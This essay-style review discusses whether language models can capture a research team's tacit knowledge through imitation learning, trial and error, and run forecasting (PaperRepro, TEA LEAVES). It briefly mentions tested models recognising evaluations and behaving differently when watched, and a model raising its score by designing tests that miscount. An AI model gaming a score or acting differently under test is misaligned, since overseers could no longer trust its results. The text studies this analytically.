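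Collins and Thorne note that overshadowing could also explain the apocalypse result. If so, the models failed because too much had been written about the standard puzzle, and recordings of experts' conversations would not necessarily have helped. For a research archive, overshadowing may be the more worrying problem. A model that had read thousands of reports that attributed null results to small samples might give the deception team's successors the same explanation. The old team would have checked whether the tested model had recognised the test.

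### Questions that only an insider would ask

A later study, *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing expert knowledge. The team, which includes two physics professors at Cardiff University, asked a panel of models whether gravitational-wave detectors could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most of the answers blandly described how the detectors work. Some included suggestions that nobody who had worked with the experiment would make, either because the large detectors cannot be turned or because nobody knows in advance when a wave will arrive or from which direction.

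The researchers also asked models to write up an invented discovery for a physics journal. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had supposedly detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling towards each other. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the pair's gravitational waves would have been too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

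Models did much better on settled questions. In November 2025, the two physicists marked GPT-5.1's answers to 11 basic questions, five about a constant of atomic physics and six about gravitational waves. They gave each answer between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins and Thorne would predict this contrast, but the insider questions were also harder. Collins and colleagues do not say how many models they asked those questions or how physicists scored on them. The limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks, so the models that missed it did not lack access to it. Those models had also been told to write up the discovery, and a model may follow an instruction without checking its premise.

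Even at the research frontier, Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science. By the end of a PhD, researchers in such a field agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Time and resources limit the work, rather than creativity or the need to persuade colleagues. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines should not make valuable contributions to it. Some safety research may be similar, such as running an agreed test on each new model. Deciding whether a misleading answer is deception or a mistake is different, because researchers can disagree about what should count as deception.

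The exception may be too narrow. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that general-purpose models predicted experimental results better than neuroscientists did. Even among answers from people with the most self-reported expertise on an item, only 66.2% were correct, still below the models' accuracy. Neuroscience does not look like a field with near-total agreement on method. Predicting a result is a different task from deciding whether to believe it, but it is one use of research judgement.

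### Interactional expertise

Collins's own career is an odd precedent for a model that learns a field from its language. By the late 1990s, after several years among gravitational-wave physicists, he found that he could join their technical discussions although he was not a physicist. He called this interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain that a person can come to understand a practice by immersion in practitioners' talk, without ever doing it. The person cannot learn to carry out the practice that way, but may be able to make technical judgements about it as well as practitioners do. Collins and Evans also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that in any test using language alone, such a person could in principle be indistinguishable from a practitioner. They present it as a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

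In 2000, Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, argued to Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low level of noise that LIGO needed, and that the extra length of the 4-kilometre detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, which LIGO would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could produce noise of its own, though he considered this a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle. A reader can follow every step of this exchange and still have no idea what to ask next. Collins and Evans use this difference between following an exchange and knowing what to ask to distinguish interactional expertise from the feeling of understanding that a clear explanation gives.

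Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a formal imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. Collins had spent almost a decade in the field by then. However, the rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove signs of style.

This matters for the laser study's awkward finding that every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins could not have built a gravitational-wave detector, but he could ask its director a good question. Likewise, a model might help someone judge a design even if it could not teach them to build the device. In research done mostly in code, much of the help newcomers would want from a model is with judging designs. An AI agent can also run the code, so it need not be limited to talking about the practice.

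A language model resembles an interactional expert in that both got their command of the field from language. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that they learn in different ways. People learn first in a family, then at school, and only then in a specialist group, and at each stage other people restrict what the learner hears. A model starts with writing from everywhere, in which outlying views may be as prominent as accepted ones, and its developers correct it afterwards. Collins had argued since the 1990s that a machine would not need a human body to learn a human language but would need to become socialised, and he did not think computers could be.

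That is a reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't settle whether a model has interactional expertise. Collins and Evans say that understanding, in their sense, should be tested in conversation. If a model reliably asked Barish the right next question, there would be a strong case that it understood in that sense, however it had learned. The models that Collins and colleagues tried fell short of that standard on the breathing wave and the impossible neutron star.

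### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

Some philosophers use "tacit knowledge" for something that a model could have without any socialising. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of what it would take for a neural network to know a rule. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes its behaviour. This lies between explicit knowledge, where a program contains a statement of the rule and looks it up, and mere conformity, where a system gives the right answers, perhaps because it has memorised each one.

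Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must mean something.
- *Causal systematicity*: a single internal mechanism must handle all the cases that share a pattern of meaning. For example, one mechanism would produce "Paris" for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is, however someone worded it.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that sets that mechanism going.

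Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share any identical property. Budding argues the condition is too strict. Language models convert words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

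Her evidence for causal systematicity is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a small part of the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to paraphrases of the targeted sentence mostly changed too, while its answers about unrelated subjects mostly did not. If the model had memorised separate sentences, only the targeted sentence should have changed.

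Budding calls this preliminary. The edits sometimes didn't carry over to paraphrases, and sometimes changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not have identified where the model stores the fact. GPT-J was also an early model, although Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that later ones have tacit knowledge too.

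The Eiffel Tower example also shows why Budding does not contradict Collins and Thorne. The tower's location is in every guidebook, so it is explicit knowledge in Collins's terms. It can still be tacit in Davies's sense, because the model contains no sentence stating it. Davies is concerned with the form in which a system stores what it has learned. Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and is concerned with what people have put into words and how they pass on the rest. A model could therefore meet all of Davies's conditions without containing any knowledge that had stayed inside a closed group.

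Davies's conditions could still help someone preserve a team's skill. Suppose a model trained on the deception team's records correctly flags the runs that the team distrusted. It may have memorised those runs, or it may have one mechanism that responds whenever the tested model seems to have recognised the test. Only the mechanism would help much with a new run. Researchers could in principle distinguish the two with an experiment like Meng and colleagues', by disabling the suspected mechanism and checking whether the trained model stops flagging all such runs or only a few.

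### Recorded talk, silent logs and a vanished community

Collins and Thorne anticipate the reply that people can now record their talk and give it to a model. They accept that the technology is at or near that point, and imagine a model learning gravitational-wave physics from the community's conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. But they think adding speech in bulk would be dangerous, because scientists keep their discussions reliable by controlling who takes part, and nobody could control that much new material in the same way. They add that Collins, though fluent, lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and that the model would lack one too.

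The worry about control is much weaker for an archive of one team's meetings than for a model that learns from everybody's speech, because the team has already decided who was in the room. Collins and Thorne also count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. By that standard, a research group's saved chat already contains some of the talk that they say models never see. There is a little evidence that such material could help. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes language models trained on records of simulated agents interacting in a spatial planning task. These models coped better with situations that an expert acting alone would rarely meet. A planning task for simulated agents is very different from a physics meeting, but a record of experts correcting other people's mistakes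 might help for the same reason.

The objection that models lack an apprenticeship is harder to answer. A new member of a team understands its shorthand partly because of years of earlier training, and can ask when something makes no sense. A model has been trained on the textbooks, but it can't ask the people in a recorded conversation to explain what they meant.

Another reply is that logs contain information nobody has put into words. Collins and Thorne do not discuss this reply, which is an inference from what logs contain. They divide knowledge mainly into what people say and what people write, but the record of an experiment also shows what happened, whether or not anyone understood it. A model given the measurements from fifty TEA lasers and a note of which ones worked might have found that short capacitor leads mattered before any physicist had mentioned it.

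But somebody would have had to measure the leads, and few people would have thought to in 1971. The reply is stronger for computational research, where software can save most settings automatically and a model might learn from logged runs which ones tend to matter. It is weaker if the team disagreed about what counted as success. A log can show that a deception test gave a score of 0.3, but not whether the team still thought the score measured deception.

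The last reply is about time, and it too is an inference, not something Collins and Thorne propose. They argue in part that models lag behind a conversation that keeps moving. Once a community has dispersed, that conversation stops, and there is no changing consensus for a model to keep up with. Whatever the team said and never recorded is still missing, but the gap no longer grows. A model that had matched the team's understanding on the team's last day would not fall behind again.

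However, a model could not keep that understanding current. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who has only the language of a practice depends on its practitioners, and that the language would atrophy or become distorted without regular contact with them. They say this idea still needs testing. A model's weights do not fade as a person's memory does, but its words would stay the same while the AI systems they described changed, and it would not be part of researchers' arguments about what the words should now mean.

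## How training can turn records and trial runs into skill

A model can learn a skill that nobody has written down through imitation or trial and error. In imitation learning, the model is trained to do what an expert did, which requires good records of the expert at work. In trial and error, the model learns from how its own attempts turn out, so there must be a way to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

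### Learning to predict the expert's next move

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's work as a series of situations and actions. For each recorded situation, the model gives a probability to every action the expert might have taken. Training then adjusts the weights to maximise the sum, over all recorded steps, of

log p(the expert's action | what was observed).

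Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models train on the same objective as behavior cloning, with the text so far as the observation and the next piece of text as the action. A language model trained on a team's transcripts and logs is therefore already imitating the team.

Suppose the deception team's logs include the tested models' answers, and that one researcher stopped 20% of her runs early. A model that predicts from this rate alone gives each early stop a probability of 0.2, whose natural logarithm is about -1.6. Suppose also that she nearly always stopped a run when the answers began to mention "this scenario", a sign that the tested model had recognised the test. A model that also uses the phrase can give those stops a probability of 0.9, which raises the logarithm to about -0.1. Training therefore pushes the weights towards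 using the phrase. Nobody has to state the rule, as they would for an expert system, and the researcher may not know that she follows one.

A model can learn misleading regularities as readily as useful ones. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will succeed in every training example. If the researcher who stopped most runs also gave her runs unusually short names, a model could likewise predict many of the stops from the names. It would still do well on new records from the same team, because those runs follow the same naming pattern, but it would fail on the successors' runs. The laser builders copied the important details along with the rest, but a model that can predict stops from names is less likely to learn anything from the answers.

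### How a 1% error rate can spoil a whole task

Behaviour cloning trains a model on situations the expert encountered. When the model acts on its own, its mistakes lead to situations that are missing from its training data. For example, a careful researcher who never runs a test with the wrong settings leaves no record of how to recover from that mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic worst-case bound. If a model has an average error rate of ε in situations drawn from the expert's own work, and each of T steps carries a penalty of at most 1, the model's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, the largest penalty possible for the whole task.

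This worst case is possible because an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps may mean that the model always gets one particular step wrong. If that is the first step, and the model never returns to a situation it knows, all 100 steps go wrong. In a milder case that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes with the same figures.

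Their remedy is to keep the expert involved, using a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains again on all the examples so far. If the model ends up with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra penalty over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds a penalty of at most 1 instead of 100. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

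When a researcher interrupts an AI agent to tell it that a test is measuring politeness, the researcher shows what an expert would do in a situation the agent created. DAgger collects this kind of example, as long as somebody saves it and trains a model on it. Nobody can supply more examples once the team has dispersed, so a team that wanted to pass on its skill this way would have to let the model make mistakes while team members were still around to correct them.

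### When longer tasks need not be harder

Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. It disappears under the following conditions:

- The model trains on the log-probability objective, rather than on a simple count of mistakes.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the model is capable of representing the expert's behaviour.
- The model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do.

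The expected shortfall then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task if every step adds to the score. If the total score has a fixed maximum, such as one point for success at the end, the shortfall need not grow with length. Roughly, this is because the log-probability objective fits whole sequences of actions. The bound on the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence shrinks as the number of recorded sequences grows, and doesn't depend on their length. The 1% error rate in the older calculation can therefore fall when recordings are longer, because they contain more evidence about the same weights.

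Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and in both, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. They also proved that, without further assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on plain imitation under these conditions.

Research probably doesn't meet the conditions. Two good researchers may make different decisions about the same failing run, and so may one researcher on different days. For experts who vary like this, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length if every step matters. The guarantees also depend on the number of complete recordings. The deception team has 5,000 logged runs but may have completed only twenty projects, so a model would have thousands of examples for learning when to stop a run and perhaps only twenty for learning how to steer a project from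 the first idea.

The assumption that the model can represent the expert's behaviour is just as important. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without it, ordinary training may select a model whose error grows with the sequence's length, even if training could have produced one that imitates the expert closely over the whole sequence. They prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this growth in general. A different statistical method could avoid it in principle, but is too hard to compute in practice. They mention that the assumption can fail when, for example, the model has too little capacity or the expert has information that the model lacks. Larger models may help with capacity, but they can't supply information that is missing from the record.

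All of this applies to choices among separate options, such as which word to write or which command to run. Errors can compound much more severely in physical control, where an action might be a force or an angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. More training on the same demonstrations doesn't remove the problem, but demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes compounding errors as milder when the choices are discrete. A robot that learned from video how to hang a sapphire crystal from a greased thread would therefore face a harder problem than a model that learned from logs how to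 run code. For physical tasks, recordings of experts recovering from awkward starting points would be especially valuable, and experts might otherwise leave these recoveries out of a demonstration.

Language models that see their own earlier mistakes during a long task also become more likely to make new ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Asking models to check their own work did not fully fix this. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this worked because the test task did not depend on steps from much earlier, whereas research projects usually do. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these experiments, larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but it went away when models reasoned at length before answering. It may be a smaller problem for models that do this.

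### What the expert saw and the record left out

A model also imitates an expert less well when the record omits something the expert saw, such as the plot that led a researcher to stop a run. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such context as available to the expert but not the imitator "due to imperfect data logging or expert knowledge". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes this context from influences that the expert couldn't see either, which add noise and can create false correlations. For example, an unnoticed server fault might cut some runs short and corrupt their scores. A model might then learn that researchers stop runs with those scores, even though the fault ended them.

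More records of the same kind may not help. In a driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a human driver responds to other cars' horns, but the recordings contain only images. In one version, any policy the imitator learns scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1. In another, the imitator can match the driver without hearing the horns, because the images are enough to work out the right action. Missing context is therefore less damaging if it has left traces elsewhere in the data. If the researcher told a colleague in the chat what the plot looked like, a model trained on both the chat and the log might learn what she was responding to.

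A model that lacks the expert's information can also become wrongly confident. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When the model plays, it can't tell which box to open, so it picks one at random. Because the chosen box contained the prize in every recording, the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is and predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is one in two.

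The model's mistake is to treat its own action as if an informed expert had chosen it. Ortega and colleagues show that the model should treat the action as an intervention, which changes what happens next but carries no information about where the prize was. Its estimate then stays at one half. Calculating this correctly in general requires knowing what caused what in the original data. They add that the problem has little effect when the model's observations are detailed enough to reveal what the expert knew.

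In research, a model trained by imitation might learn that any version of a test that the deception team dropped was bad. The team read the conversations before dropping a version, but a model that has not read them may drop one more or less at random and then describe it as a failure in its notes. The successors would have no reason to doubt notes that sounded like the team's own.

### Trial and error as reinvention

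A model can avoid some of these problems by learning from results instead of from the expert. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program or person scores them, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent can also keep written notes on what worked, without changing its weights. Logged runs can also be used to train a small model that predicts results without imitating anyone.

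Trial and error requires neither an expert nor a record of the expert's reasons. It can also find methods that the original community missed, as some laser builders did when they used banister rail for electrodes. But the knowledge comes from new attempts, so this is reinvention in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, and the model may end up with a different skill that happens to score well. That difference matters if successors want to know why the old team distrusted certain runs, though it may not if they only want a working laser.

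Trial and error also needs quick results. If each attempt takes two hours, a group with 50 machines can make 1,000 attempts in 40 hours. If each takes a week, 1,000 attempts take 20 weeks. Choosing a research question to spend a year on may produce only one result a year, and other decisions will also have affected that result. Trial and error is therefore much better for learning how to get an experiment to run than for learning which experiments to run.

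The results must be trustworthy too, because the model learns whatever raises its score. A TEA laser that makes the wall smoke is hard to misread. But a model scored on how much deception its tests find could raise its score by designing tests that count polite evasions as lies, and the score would not reveal the mistake. The old team would have needed its judgement to choose the score.

### PaperRepro

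Reproducing a published machine-learning result meets both needs fairly well, since the code often runs in hours and the paper states roughly what result to expect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent system for this task called PaperRepro. It reads a paper and writes code to reproduce its results. They describe the details that the paper omits as tacit knowledge, and divide it into Collins's three kinds. They define each kind by the resources that an agent needs before it can settle a missing implementation decision:

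- *Relational*: the paper alone is not enough, but the agent can settle the decision with the papers it cites and their code.
- *Somatic*: the agent must also run its own attempt and read the error messages, training logs and scores.
- *Collective*: the agent must also have a wider set of papers that share the same practices, with their code and the results of trying to reproduce them.

These definitions are testable, but they count a decision as tacit only if the agent can recover it with all of these resources. A system could therefore recover all of a paper's "tacit knowledge" and still miss much of what its authors knew. The definitions also depend on the agent. If a better model can guess a setting from the paper alone, the setting is no longer tacit, even though nobody has written it down.

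Li and colleagues' examples of somatic knowledge are array dimensions, numerical stability and training schedules, none of which involve the body. Programmers learn about these by debugging and could often explain them in a comment, which would make them relational in Collins's scheme. The collective kind is also narrower than Collins's. It consists of conventions that a model can infer from finished code and test runs, such as standard ways to prepare data, and leaves out a community's judgement about what counts as a good result.

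PaperRepro has a mechanism for each kind. To recover relational knowledge, it ranks the cited papers that have public code by how useful their code would be, and keeps the best few. It then works out which components it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write from scratch. In the recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the code in its first drafts came from other papers, either unchanged or adapted.

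For somatic knowledge, the system runs the draft, compares the results with the expected ones, writes a repair plan and tries again. It stops when the gap is small enough or it has used up its budget.

For collective knowledge, the system practises on 191 training papers, which it sorts into groups with similar methods. A language model looks for practices that recur in at least half of a group. The system keeps those that also reliably improve reproduction of a separate set of 30 papers. It stores them as written notes and retrieves the relevant ones for each new paper. In one case, over three rounds of practice, the notes went from basic engineering rules to training tricks, and then to advice on simplifying a model's design.

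None of this changes any weights. The main experiments use Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, without further training. The practice is better described as trial and error followed by externalisation, which means turning tacit knowledge into instructions that someone else can follow. One benefit is that other models can use the notes too. Li and colleagues gave notes written by two models to four others, and the notes improved the results of all four.

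### How well PaperRepro works

The test set contains 40 papers across ten tasks in recommendation systems, time-series analysis and graph learning. The main measure is the performance gap between the generated code and the paper's official code, as a percentage of whichever performance is higher. Code that doesn't run scores zero for performance. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for AutoReproduce, the best of the earlier systems. PaperRepro's gap ranged from 3.27% in long-term forecasting to 25.44% in detecting anomalies in time series. Experts who read the code also preferred PaperRepro's, rating it 8.49 out of 10 on average, against 6.23 for AutoReproduce's.

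Li and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time and measured the average gap again in two of the three fields:

| Version of PaperRepro | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without reuse of cited code (relational) | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without notes from practice (collective) | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without the ranking of cited papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
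| Without running and repairing the code (somatic) | 49.55% | 52.33% |

Running the code mattered most, which is unsurprising because a single unrepaired error can reduce a program's performance to zero. The notes also made a large difference. Without them, PaperRepro did slightly worse than AutoReproduce's averages of about 33% and 36% in the same two fields. Its lead therefore seems to depend on having practised on many similar papers. That is encouraging for a field with hundreds of published papers and working code, but less so for a small team with unusual methods.

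Removing the ranking did more damage than removing the reuse of cited code altogether. This may be partly because the system also uses the ranking to group its practice papers, so removing it affects the notes too. But the result fits Sandia's experience that a large archive is of little use until someone has chosen the parts worth looking at.

These figures don't measure how much of each kind of knowledge a paper omits, because the parts depend on one another. The notes come from repeated attempts to run code, and removing one part may prevent another from working.

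The 10.04% may also overstate the system's ability. When PaperRepro repairs its code, its instructions include the results it is supposed to reach. This is legitimate, since anyone reproducing a paper can look up its reported results, but it lets the system keep adjusting the code until the numbers match. Two errors that cancel out would then look like success. The experts' ratings are somewhat reassuring because they covered whether the code followed the paper's method.

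Li and colleagues chose test papers dated 2025 or later to reduce the risk that the model's training data included them. However, at least three were online as preprints in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 may have trained on those and others. The paper also describes the benchmark inconsistently. The appendix lists test papers for filling gaps in time series and for graphs that change over time, but the results include neither task. The results do include two other graph-learning tasks for which the appendix lists no papers.

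Even so, PaperRepro is reasonable evidence that trial and error can recover practical details that a paper leaves out. The deception team's successors could use a similar system to get an old test working again. If the team's log listed a score of 0.3 for a model that was still available, the system could adjust the settings until it got the same score, and might recover several undocumented choices by doing so. A new test on a new model would have no earlier score to match. The system could probably still get the code to run, but the successors would have to decide for themselves whether the test measured deception.

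## How well models predict the outcome of an experiment

When a researcher stops a run early, she is predicting that it is not worth finishing. Most research judgement is hard to score, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the group had pursued a different question. This kind of judgement is easier to score, because someone can let the run finish and compare the result with the prediction. The comparison does not show whether the experiment was worth doing.

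### The TEA LEAVES benchmark

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on TEA LEAVES, a collection of 682 real language-model training runs from public records. It contains 150 runs each of pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 community runs that 184 authors had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

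The forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code. It then predicts the curve's value at eight later points, from 30% of the way through the run to the end. In pretraining and fine-tuning, the curve shows the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text and usually falls smoothly. In reinforcement learning, the curve usually shows the reward, which is the score the model's attempts earn and is much noisier than the loss.

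The simplest forecast is that the curve will stay at its last value. To calculate a model's skill, Zhao and colleagues divide its average error by the error of this simple forecast and subtract the result from 1. A model with 34% of the simple forecast's error therefore has a skill of 0.66. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does worse than the simple forecast scores below 0.

In one small pretraining run, for example, the loss had fallen from 11.21 to 6.79 by the 20% mark. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the actual figure was 5.14. Its average error over the eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for a forecast that repeated 6.79 at every point, so its skill on this run was 0.96.

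Scores for groups of runs use the geometric mean of the error ratios, so halving the error on one run offsets doubling it on another. If a model's error is 0.25 times the simple forecast's error on one run and 1.5 times on a second, the combined ratio is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61 and the skill is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. A skill of 0.66 therefore doesn't mean a model removed 66% of the total error.

### Loss curves and reward curves

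Prediction skill depended heavily on the kind of run. The table compares Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with LC-PFN, the best curve fitter in the main comparison. LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves, and it extends a curve without any information about the experiment.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
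| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

With pretraining and fine-tuning combined, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. So on smooth curves, the shape of the curve provides most of the information needed to predict the outcome, and a forecaster can do well without knowing anything about training.

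Claude Opus 5 did better on these runs when it received only the curve (0.71) than when it also received the settings, description and code (0.65). Most of the drop came from 50 fine-tuning runs that went through the same data several times. When the prompt stated the number of passes, Claude Opus 5 typically predicted 2.7 times as much further improvement as occurred, and 43 of its 47 valid explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Only two did when it had the curve alone. GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted its forecasts in the same direction but by less, and became more accurate. Both models seem to have got the direction of repetition's effect on the loss right. The size of the effect is harder to find in a textbook, and a practitioner might learn it by watching runs.

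The language models had a clearer advantage on reward curves, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and LC-PFN scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from the text, since Claude Opus 5 scored 0.33 with the curve alone. Accuracy on loss curves did not guarantee accuracy on reward curves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro equalled GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored -0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept predicting that rewards would rise.

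Text also helped on pretraining runs with a long warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) gradually increases. During warmup, a model may still be learning even if its curve is flat. When warmup took up at least half of the visible curve, the text cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

However, the models may know more about the type of experiment than about the particular one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each run's information with that of another run from the same source on 100 loss-curve questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's error barely changed. Many of the real descriptions were templates, with only six different texts for the 150 pretraining runs, so they often contained little about the particular run.

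### Sparse logs and failing runs

On the community runs, the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to about 0.3, and LC-PFN's fell to almost zero. The 92 reinforcement-learning runs in this set were the hardest to predict, and on them GPT-5.6 Sol and two other language models did about as well as repeating the last value.

The community logs were much sparser, with 7 measurements in a typical stretch covering 2% of a run, compared with 59 in the other sets. To find out how much this mattered, Zhao and colleagues fitted the best smooth curve they could to each run with hindsight. The error of that fit is roughly the lowest any smooth forecast could achieve. It was 9% of the simple forecast's error on the well-logged runs and 22.5% on the community runs. When they deleted measurements from the well-logged runs to match the community logs, the figure rose to 13.2%, and to 21.4% when they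 also added similar noise.

On a logarithmic scale, thin logging and noise together reproduce 95% of the gap, while thin logging alone accounts for only about 40%. Both figures concern the lowest possible error, so they don't show that better logging would have restored 95% of the skill that the language models lost.

Even so, the result is a warning to anyone who wants to leave useful records, because a team can explain an old run years later if somebody remembers it, but it can't go back and take more measurements. Better documentation did not make up for logs with few measurements here. Adding everything recoverable from the authors' published notes, or removing the details that identified the experiment, changed the models' errors by at most 4%.

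No forecaster reliably warned that a run was going to fail. Zhao and colleagues matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. The failures included runs where the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered. At 2% of the run's planned length before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time. At 10% before the failure, this fell to 61% for Claude Opus 5 and 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

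With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, Claude Opus 5 caught 29% of the failures, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%, and an ordinary statistical model that used only the curve caught 41%. A simple threshold on one measure caught 51%, but the researchers had used that measure to label 38 of the failures. The language models cited the run's settings as the problem in 77% of their false alarms, compared with 50% of their correct early alarms. They seem to have flagged settings that looked risky but were fine.

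Zhao and colleagues suggest that what a researcher would inspect next, such as the model's outputs, may contain better warning signs. This fits the hypothetical researcher who stopped deception tests because the tested model's answers began to mention "this scenario", even though her score curve might have looked normal.

### Past runs help more than extra effort

The largest improvement came from showing the model similar experiments. For 123 questions about loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol received the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726. The search excluded runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ only in a few settings). These curves cut the model's error by 39%. Showing it three random runs made almost no difference, and choosing similar runs from a database of only 17 cut the error by 10%, which could be chance.

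The larger database helped because it usually contained a closer match. The error fell by 15% for the quarter of questions whose nearest match was least similar, and by 40% to 53% for each of the other three quarters. Most matches (93%) came from the same project as the question. Retrieval also more than doubled the error on at least one question in ten. The deception team's 5,000 logged runs would therefore be most useful to successors who run similar experiments, and less useful to those running a new test on a new kind of model.

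*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results for new settings. It covers more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research environments, which took over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Models had to predict which changes to a training or inference method would help most. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. In a research loop with a fixed number of choices, this knowledge increased the best gain by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments increased it by 11.6%. If this holds more widely, some of the knowledge in a vanished team's logs would remain useful to people doing somewhat different work.

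Giving the models tools helped much less. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents that could open files and run Python, with or without a tool for searching papers and code. The agents fitted curves and read the code as a researcher might, at roughly 2 to 18 times the cost of a single answer. Claude Opus 5 gained about 0.1 on fine-tuning runs and little elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing. In a smaller trial, giving the models related runs cut the error of a single answer by 24% for Claude Opus 5 and 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents given the same runs did no better. No agent in that trial changed a forecast after writing it down.

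### Training a small model on public runs

A group that keeps good logs can also train a model on them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model with about 2 billion weights, on 918 public runs, which took a little over an hour on one GPU. The trained model scored 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, about the same as Claude Opus 5. A version with 9 billion weights, which was trained on 8,727 runs and also took short descriptions as input, scored 0.73 and 0.71.

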